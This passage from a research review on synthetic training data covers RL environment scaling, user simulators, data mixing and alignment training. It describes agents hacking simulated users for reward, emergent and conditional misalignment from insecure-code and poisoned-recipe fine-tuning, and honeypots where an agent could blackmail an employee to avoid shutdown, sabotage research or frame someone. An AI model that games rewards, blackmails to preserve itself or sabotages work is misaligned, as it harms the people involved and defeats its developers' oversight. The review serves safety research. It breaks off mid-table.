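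*Agent-World* (2026) measured the effect over a much larger range, from no training environments to 1,978. Average accuracy in four test areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web search improved most, from 7.0% to 47.0%, while accuracy on tasks with a Postgres database rose from 4.8% to 19.9%. The gains were large between 10 and 500 environments and smaller after that. Because the starting model had no training in these environments, some of the total gain may come from general practice with tools. The continued improvement from 100 to 500 environments is better evidence that the number of environments matters, though adding environments can also add tasks.

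The kind of environment matters as well as the number. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four types of task: working out a program's output, inferring its input, inferring the program itself from examples, and fuzzing (searching for inputs that expose errors). A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics benchmarks, which were outside its training subject, than one trained on the real problems. It also solved more programming problems when allowed ten attempts at each. The two sets differed in more than the number of task types, so variety may not account for the whole advantage.

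Developers don't yet know how many environments are enough. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would produce a larger gain even if every environment helped equally. It would be fairer to add the same number each time and check whether the new environments have different rules or only different names for the same tools.

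## Does training with more varied simulated users carry over to real people?

Making a simulated user more varied can help an assistant deal with other simulated users. There is much less evidence that it helps with real people, and that evidence suggests the variety has to resemble theirs. The most direct test is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one assistant against different simulated users and asked people to compare them. People preferred the version whose simulated user had learned from real messages. They showed no preference for the version trained against a language model that was only role-playing a user.

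### How a simulator becomes part of the environment

A user simulator lets an assistant train on whole conversations without people. In each conversation, the simulator gets a goal that is hidden from the assistant, such as making a text shorter. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. A program or a judge model with access to the goal then scores the result. GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares the scores of several conversations that begin from the same starting point.

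When an agent uses a tool, a program determines what happens next. In a conversation, the user does. Write $s(u \mid h, a)$ for the probability that the simulator sends message $u$ after conversation $h$ and the assistant's reply $a$. Training looks for the assistant $\pi$ that maximises

$$J_s(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, s)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole conversation and $R(\tau)$ its score. The developer wants a high score with people, which is the same expression with human behaviour $p$ in place of $s$. The simulator's habits shape every later message in the conversation, so the assistant can raise its training score by adapting to habits that people don't have.

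Most simulators are chat models instructed to act like users. They tend to be cooperative, tidy and predictable, probably because developers trained them to be helpful and explicit. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table but doesn't say when. If the assistant guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it asks, it succeeds 90% of the time when the user answers and fails when the user gives up. If users answer with probability $r$, asking succeeds with probability $0.9r$, which beats guessing only if $r$ is above about 0.56. A cooperative simulator always answers, so the assistant learns to ask every time. If only half of real users answer, asking succeeds 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

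An assistant trained with simulated users who answer its clarifying questions 80% to 100% of the time would still learn to ask every time, even if those users wrote in a hundred different styles. To learn when to guess instead, it needs some simulated users for whom guessing is better, and a way to recognise them, such as a curt first message.

### One assistant, several simulators

Suh and colleagues started every main run from the same Qwen chat model with 3 billion parameters, and kept the judges, scoring instructions and RL algorithm fixed. Each run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Only the simulator changed, and the four main simulators all came from one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters:

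- **Basic role-player.** The model receives a goal and instructions to act as a user, and writes every user message.
- **Role-player with a real opening.** The conversation starts with a real person's first message, and the model role-plays the rest.
- **Role-player with personas.** The conversation also starts with a real message, and the model receives a persona chosen at random. One persona is impatient, one makes typing errors in about a fifth of its words, one asks side questions that the assistant can't answer, and one is the default user.
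- **Fine-tuned simulator.** The conversation starts with a real message, and the model that continues it has trained on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Even without the added personas, the role-player had explicit default instructions to behave less like an assistant by being vague at first, making occasional mistakes and avoiding too much detail.

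Real messages can be formulaic too. To remove prompts that many WildChat users had pasted in, the researchers dropped every conversation whose opening contained a seven-word sequence found more than 100 times in the collection. This cut the English conversations from 474,405 to 301,396. The same filter removed about three-quarters of the English conversations in a later, larger WildChat release.

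### What people preferred

The researchers recruited 283 people online to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant chatted with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. After each turn, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. The win rates count a tie as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
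|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

When the basic role-player acted as the user, RL against it raised the judges' average score from 68.5 out of 100 for the untrained model (the original chat model, before RL) to 88.5. But people liked the resulting assistant no better than the untrained one. Some called its replies polished but stiff and full of bullet points. People more often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and aware of the context, though some found its replies too long or too literary.

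A win rate of 58% is a modest preference, and the study covered only English writing tasks and a small assistant. The two simulators also used different opening messages, because the basic role-player wrote its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the later messages. No participant tried an assistant trained with personas, so the evidence on personas comes from automated tests.

### Personas and larger role-players

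The main automated test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. The assistant receives the conversation so far and writes one reply. Three judge models then check the reply against about 11 requirements. Training used different judges.

| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
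| Role-player with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Role-player with personas, newer 14-billion-parameter model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Role-player with personas, newer 32-billion-parameter model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |

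Each step towards realism improved the role-player's results, but the fine-tuned simulator of the same size still did better. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. Personas added little on this test. The assistant trained with them beat the one trained with only a real opening 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error. The real opening had given a clear gain over the basic role-player.

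Role-playing with a larger or more capable model did not help significantly. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without writing more like a real user. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help, at least from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions also predicted held-out user messages better, so they had probably learned more about how people write.

The benefit depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, 11.8 more in role play and 10.2 more in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

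WildBench and the fine-tuning data both come from WildChat, which probably gave the fine-tuned simulator an advantage. The study with people did not have that overlap, and its results also favored the fine-tuned simulator.

A developer with enough real conversations may not need a simulator for every purpose. The researchers also trained an assistant to write single replies to real conversations, using the same judges and algorithm. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, about as many as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. Single-reply training can't reward a question that only helps later in a conversation, and the simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher in full conversations with five different simulators.

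### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Studies with people are expensive, so developers can instead test an assistant with simulators it did not train against. Suh and colleagues did this with new goals, using the judges from training. The scores are out of 100:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
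| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants scored almost the same when the basic role-player acted as the user. Their scores differed more with the fine-tuned simulators, and the gap between assistants trained with role-play and those trained with real messages widened as the conversation went on. Personas helped more here than on WildBench, adding about two points over a real opening alone with either fine-tuned simulator.

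The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later conversations with other assistants, mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Its results suggest that the benefit is not limited to users from one period. But a simulator can become less realistic during training, because the assistant changes and may lead conversations into situations that were not in the simulator's data. Restarting often from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns would limit this, though the assistant would get less practice at planning ahead.

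Tests with unfamiliar simulators can rank assistants correctly and still exaggerate the improvement. When tested with each of the two fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two assistants. Part of that gain may reflect what the judges score highly, since the same judges were used in training.

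The choice of new simulator also affects how much a test tells us about real people. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with GPT-4o mini as the user, then tested it with either GPT-4.1 or a stricter prompt for GPT-4o mini. Average scores rose slightly on two benchmarks and from 0.173 to about 0.21 on a third, which involves long tasks with tools. This shows that the agent did not depend on one exact simulator. But the replacements made fewer mistakes in playing the user, so the test is weak evidence about people, who make more mistakes.

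### Exploiting a predictable simulator

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, changed how predictable a simulator was without changing the model behind it. They trained a Qwen agent with 32 billion parameters on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user at a sampling temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. Temperature $T$ changes a token's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

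If two possible next words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first to about 98%. The low-temperature simulator therefore gives nearly the same reply whenever the conversation is the same.

The agent trained at low temperature learned faster, earned higher rewards, and kept its high scores when the researchers tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2. But with GPT-4.1 as the user, its success rate on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at high temperature earned lower rewards in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. Zeng and colleagues call the failure user-simulator hacking, because the agent seems to learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable answers from one model.

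A developer watching only the training reward would have chosen the worse agent. Because both runs used the same source model and tasks, the result is good evidence that variety helps by itself. But a high temperature only samples more widely from what DeepSeek-V3.2 is already likely to produce, and GPT-4.1 is also a chat model simulating a user.

### Tasks built backwards from successful tool calls

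The task can also make a simulated user too easy. Many developers generate tasks for tool-using agents by taking a sequence of tool calls that worked, such as checking a balance and making a transfer, and having a language model write a matching request, such as "Pay my bill". Zeng and colleagues object that these tasks mostly follow "happy paths", where nothing goes wrong. The account has enough money, the rules allow the payment, and the user never has to settle for something else. An agent can fit such data perfectly by always carrying out the request, as with the "always Y" data described earlier.

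Their own method starts from the rules. One model writes a company policy and turns it into database constraints that reject forbidden actions. A second sets up situations close to a limit, such as a trip with two flights booked when the maximum is three. Two more roles, a client and a consultant, then explore what the client can achieve, and the database state they reach becomes the target. The agent must later reach that state while talking to a simulated user who is told the goal but not the steps.

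The method produced 20,000 tasks in eight areas of business. After training on them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to follow company rules while helping a simulated customer. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, which raised the score to 77.5%. The researchers did not train a matching agent on tasks built backwards, so the improvement can't be credited to the forward method alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both the training and this test, and the researchers' temperature experiment shows why a result with a familiar simulator may not hold with another.

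### Training a simulator on difficult behaviour

Simulated users can make a task look much easier or harder than it is with real people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, compared how often one fixed agent succeeded with different users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users. With three leading chat models as the user, it succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%. With two small Qwen models, its success rate was about 15 or 16 percentage points lower than with real users. With models trained to simulate users, its success rate was always within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

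Their own simulator, also called MIMESIS, has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. It first trains on the user's side of human conversations. It then trains on data in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so it learns to write a private thought before each message. In the last stage, RL rewards it for realistic imitation on a range of tasks, including 13 difficult behaviours that the researchers identified in the human data, such as not saying how they will judge the answer, repeatedly changing what they want, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. The reward also depends on whether a behaviour comes at a natural point and fits the facts of the case. The simulator loses points for describing the behaviour instead of acting it out.

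The researchers then trained agents in several task environments, with either GPT-5.5 or the larger MIMESIS as the simulated user. They tested each agent in eight environments, three of which were not used in training, with nine user models it had not trained with. Five of these were chat models and four were simulators released by other groups. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, and averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

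A close match between the training and test users can't explain this result. When GPT-5.6 played the user, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 31.10, compared with 26.85 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.6 is a successor to GPT-5.5. Similarly, in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest even when tested with the role-players. Practice with more demanding users seems to prepare an assistant for easy users better than practice with easy users prepares it for demanding ones.

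Adding feedback from the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.09. After each conversation, a coaching model read the thought and the next message and wrote a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the reply that became more likely when the agent could see the note. In the tests, the agent could not see any notes or thoughts.

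Phan and colleagues compared their simulators with real people, but tested the trained agents only with simulated users. MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in realism, variety and difficulty, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these helped the agents.

### One algorithm on real and synthetic replies

Building a realistic simulator also requires data on how users behave, so the same problem arises there. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua at Stanford describe a month of trying to train one on synthetic replies. They applied the GRPO algorithm separately to about 10,000 synthetic replies and about 10,000 real ones, with the same training setup and computing power. The reward was BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar the simulator's reply is to the reference reply. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved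 on the real data. A developer who saw only the synthetic results would have concluded that the method worked.

The difference fits the narrowness of model-written text described earlier. When asked to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, a chat model gave a balanced answer. With a more careful prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the post, reacted emotionally, or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

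The flat reward does not mean that a model can't learn from real replies. Suppose 50% of users agree with a post, 30% mock it and 20% analyse it, and the simulator can't tell which kind of user it is meant to imitate. Give a reply a similarity of 1 if it is the same kind as the reference and 0 otherwise. A simulator that always agrees has an average reward of 0.5. One that matches the real proportions has a reward of only

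$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

A similarity reward can therefore favour a simulator that is less varied than people, whereas the ordinary training loss is lowest when the simulator's probabilities match the real proportions. Suh and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter simulator with that loss, and its perplexity on held-out human messages fell from 7.43 to 4.22. Wu and Khatua eventually switched entirely to real data, although they think a small amount of it could help generate better synthetic replies.

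### More variety or more realistic variety

These experiments support the claim that more variety in simulated users makes an assistant more robust. The temperature experiment is the cleanest evidence, but it measured robustness only with another chat model. The study with 283 people supports a second claim, that the variety has to match real users, because a simulator trained on human messages helped and a basic role-player did not. But the fine-tuned simulator was probably more varied as well as more realistic, so the study can't fully separate the effects of variety and realism. Separating them would require training an assistant with a simulator that varies as much as real users do, but in different ways, and then testing the assistant with people.

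Personas, like domain randomisation, vary only what someone thought to vary. If a persona makes a typing error in every fifth word, a model can learn that regularity as another surface pattern. Phan and colleagues cite work in which hand-written directions led models to exaggerate the behaviour the directions described.

Even an exact match between training and test users may not be enough. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made users harder to deal with by replacing each sentence of a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]" with a fixed probability. The user's goals and knowledge stayed the same. They trained Qwen agents with clear or partly masked users and tested them with both. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

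| Training users | τ²-bench, clear users | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ (bookings), clear users | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking hurt every agent's performance, and training with masked users did not reliably help, even when the masking rate was the same in training and testing. On ToolWOZ, mixing the rates or increasing them gradually scored at best about 3 points higher than training with clear users, which is less than the 6.1-point spread among three runs of a single setup. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often, but hardly changed its success rate.

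GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Asking for a missing date counts the same as repeating a failed search, so the agent gets little guidance on which to do more often. Bao and colleagues changed this by having the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Their algorithm then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation.

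With this change, training with masked users helped more. On ToolWOZ with 40% masking, the success rate rose from 74.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion-parameter agent and from 72.0% to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter one. The smaller agent's gain is less than the 6.1-point spread, so more runs are needed to confirm it. The new method started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning that the GRPO agents did not have, but another method with the same start did much worse on this test. An agent trained with clear users by the new method also handled masked users at least as well as one trained with masked users by GRPO.

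## Does mixing in ordinary data correct a narrow training set?

Mixing ordinary text or conversations into a narrow training set often stops a model from applying what it learned to unrelated situations. But it can also weaken what the model learns, and the model may keep an unwanted behaviour for inputs that resemble the synthetic examples.

### What ordinary data add

Even when synthetic examples vary, they all concern the same lesson. A model trained on a thousand documents about baking cakes can lower its loss on all of them by always expecting cake, even if their wording and layout differ. Ordinary data include text where that expectation is wrong, much as negative cases do for the "always Y" data described earlier.

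If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples is ordinary, the average loss becomes

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{narrow}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes the loss term for ordinary data as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages overfitting. The term also reduces forgetting, because the model keeps training on the kind of data used in pretraining.

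Even a small share of ordinary data can greatly increase the loss from a constant bias toward the narrow topic. Suppose a model has to predict, before reading a document, whether it is about cake. If every training document is about cake, the model can assign 99.9% probability to "yes" with almost no loss. With one ordinary document for every ten about cake, the same prediction has a loss of 6.9 nats on each ordinary document, or 0.63 nats averaged over all documents. Lowering the probability to 91% reduces the average to 0.30 nats. To reduce it further, the model has to use the document's own words to tell the two kinds apart.

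### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Narrow training can shift a model's internal state towards the training topic even when the text has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift in three steps:

1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, and recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
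2. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position. Effects specific to one text mostly cancel out, which leaves the shift that is common to all of them.
3. They translated the shift into words with Patchscope, a technique that inserts it into a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. They also amplified the shift while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests.

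When the shift was amplified, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The researchers tested 33 narrowly trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, six on harmful advice, six on a word-guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. Depending on the model and training type, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. An agent based on GPT-5 had access to these results and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the results. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the output scores of the original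 and fine-tuned models, also recovered topics from the same kinds of models.

If the shift is a form of overfitting, removing it should hurt the model on its fine-tuning data and help it on other text. Minder and colleagues tested this on three small models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of each activation that lay along the shift $\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

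$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^{T}}{\lVert\delta\rVert^{2}}$$

The loss on the synthetic documents rose for all three models. On ordinary text, it fell for a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected. It rose slightly for a Gemma model, but replacing unrelated directions raised it by about as much, so the Gemma result isn't clear evidence for or against overfitting.

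One proposed explanation for these traces is that the models overfit to the topic all their examples share, since constantly representing that topic lowers the loss on every example. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Models trained on a broader domain, such as questions about food images, showed only faint traces. These comparisons fit the explanation, although the models also differed in other ways.

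### Adding web text

Minder and colleagues then kept 40,000 synthetic documents in the training set and added increasing amounts of C4, a large collection of web pages. They used three small models and three sets of false facts. Adding 4,000 web samples, one for every ten synthetic documents, substantially weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. With twice as many web samples as synthetic documents, amplifying the shift had almost no effect on what the models wrote about, though Patchscope still found some relevant tokens in the Qwen model.

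At a ratio of 1 to 0.1, the Llama model's traces disappeared almost completely, but its belief in the false facts also weakened. The number of synthetic documents had not changed, so the web text must have somehow interfered with the training. The Qwen and Gemma models showed a much weaker version of the same trade-off. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the traces and the belief.

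A later study, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), found no such consistent benefit. The researchers trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that the models being compared showed each quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

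Minder and colleagues did not match their models in this way, so weaker learning may explain some of their result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Qwen and Gemma models lost much of the trace but little of the belief. The two studies also used different quirks, different unrelated data and partly different tools.

Ordinary data can add its own surface patterns. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, with or without an equal amount of general chat data. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and models trained with it used bullet points in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The models trained without chat data had almost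 no readable traces of the bias in their activations, so mixing had little to correct.

The researchers recommend merging instead, which means scaling back the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. In one model, keeping 80% of each change left biased answers about as common as before, while keeping 60% or less brought their frequency below the researchers' threshold. As the changes were scaled back, the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards those of the original model. Merging needs no extra data, but it can't teach the model when a behaviour is inappropriate.

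### Learning the behaviour only in its original context

A model can fit a mixed dataset by learning to tell the two kinds of data apart and behaving differently on each. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of two kinds of data: ordinary helpful conversations, and code with security flaws the user had not asked for.

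Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to code less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 2% at most. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the training set, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled code, even if they were trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards.

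The condition the model learns depends on what separates the two kinds of data. In another experiment, every example was a recipe, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a set with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

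The same thing could happen with a behaviour that developers want. If all the synthetic examples of honesty are long emails and all the ordinary data are short chats, a model could learn to be especially honest in long emails. As with the earlier negative cases, the two kinds of data should match in form, so the developer would need to add ordinary long emails and short chats that show honesty.

### How much ordinary data to use

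Developers can also mix human-written and synthetic examples of the same task. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), an early study of the proportions, used eight datasets for fact checking and question answering. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on training sets of a fixed size, replacing more and more of the human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5. Performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply.

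Most of the closer comparisons used a training set of 5,000 examples, and including 125 human examples reliably gave better results than including none. Adding 200 human examples to a synthetic set helped as much as adding at least ten times as many synthetic ones, and for one dataset, as much as adding more than 17,000.

The human test questions came from the same datasets as the human training examples, so the model may have learned each dataset's conventions from a few of those examples. The human questions and answers were shorter than the synthetic ones, for instance, and the human text copied less wording from the source passages. We therefore can't tell from these results how much 125 human examples would help with requests from a different group of people.

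Newer studies do not support 90% as a general threshold. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) replaced varying shares of real recordings with synthetic speech while keeping the total amount fixed. The word error rate was 8.68% with only real speech, 8.85% with 20% synthetic speech, 8.45% with 30%, 9.31% with 50%, and 10.26% with 90%. The study recommends 10% to 30% synthetic speech, but 20% was worse than none, so the small gains at 10% and 30% may be noise.

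In pretraining, the best share of synthetic text depends on its kind. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found that using about 30% rephrased web pages worked well. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Generated textbooks needed a larger share of ordinary text, and models trained on 33% textbooks did clearly better than those trained on 67%.

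Studies disagree about how the best share of synthetic text changes with model size. Kang and colleagues found that high shares hurt larger models more. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. But 25% was the highest share tested on the larger model, so its best share could be higher.

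General data can also improve performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained small models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data lowered the loss on held-out examples of the target task. This was equivalent to having 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the subject. With 8-billion-parameter models, similar mixing raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque.

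Adding web text helped most when the target data had been rare in pretraining. When the researchers moved three-quarters of the code data into pretraining, adding web text later no longer helped. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise reports that models gained from seeing specialised data early, however much general data they received later. Kotha and Liang tested their small models on data from the same sources as the target data, so the results show that the models learned the task better, but not that this learning carries over to new phrasings.

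### What narrowly trained research models can tell us

Researchers often study safety problems by training a model on narrow data to give it a known flaw. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) argue that conclusions from such models may not carry over to ordinary training, for three main reasons. The narrow data covers little of the model's behaviour, so the loss does nothing to keep the rest normal. The training topic may become too prominent in the model's internal state. What the model learns may also be fragile and fail in a new context.

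When Slocum taught models false facts, the models brought them up in barely related conversations. This made the models poor test cases for methods of finding hidden beliefs, because the beliefs were too easy to find. Models trained on a mixture of synthetic documents and general text still believed the facts but seemed less prone to bring them up.

Cloud and Slocum also give reasons to take narrow experiments seriously. Some customers fine-tune commercial models on narrow data, so the experiments apply directly to those models. The training that leading companies do after pretraining is also much narrower. One commenter went further and argued that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow and causes the same problems in leading models. Someone replied that this may be true but that researchers' datasets are narrower still.

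Murray and colleagues found that commercial models had picked up accidental habits from separate parts of their training data, so broad training does not prevent the problem. But the size of the effect can vary greatly. Szablewski and colleagues also built their quirks into the preference data of a model's original chat training, instead of adding them afterwards. The activation oracle identified these quirks about 11% of the time on average, compared with 41% across all the directly trained models.

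Cloud and Slocum suggest putting the narrow data into a broader mixture and checking whether the effect remains. Emergent misalignment remains, but how widely it appears varies. Dubiński and colleagues found it almost only when prompts resembled the bad examples. Minder and colleagues mixed harmful medical, financial and sports advice with ordinary conversations, and the models still misbehaved on general questions almost as often as without the mixing. Harmful advice looks more like ordinary conversation than insecure code does, which may have made the behaviour less likely to stay confined to one context.

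## Does alignment training on synthetic scenarios generalise beyond them?

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, even when it has an opportunity and a reason not to. Developers can't cover every such situation, so they generate a sample and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. Some synthetic datasets have improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. The most successful ones explained or rewarded good judgement, while data that mainly showed the right choice often had narrower effects.

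### Why training on test scenarios is risky

Developers use honeypot evaluations to test whether a model misbehaves when it appears to have the chance. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence that the employee is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI refuses to blackmail anyone, the model might learn not to blackmail people in stories about emails and shutdowns, but remain willing to do harm for its goals elsewhere. Suppose that before this training it misbehaves in 20% of honeypots (tests that tempt it to misbehave) and in 20% of comparable real situations. If training lowers the first rate to 1% and the second only to 18%, the model is slightly safer, but the honeypots, which used to be an accurate test, now understate its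 real rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 18.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to fix this kind of misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than earlier training that had accidentally encouraged blackmail. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools. When acting as an agent, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

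The researchers measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots that tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first had Claude generate scenarios with a similar structure and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave. After they fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on these transcripts, the average rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test.

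They then changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the responses, they tried adding different instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only refusals. The actions were the same as before, but the responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons.

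The best dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These do not resemble the honeypots, since Claude has no tools and nothing to gain or lose. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

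| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, refusals only | 30 million | 15% |
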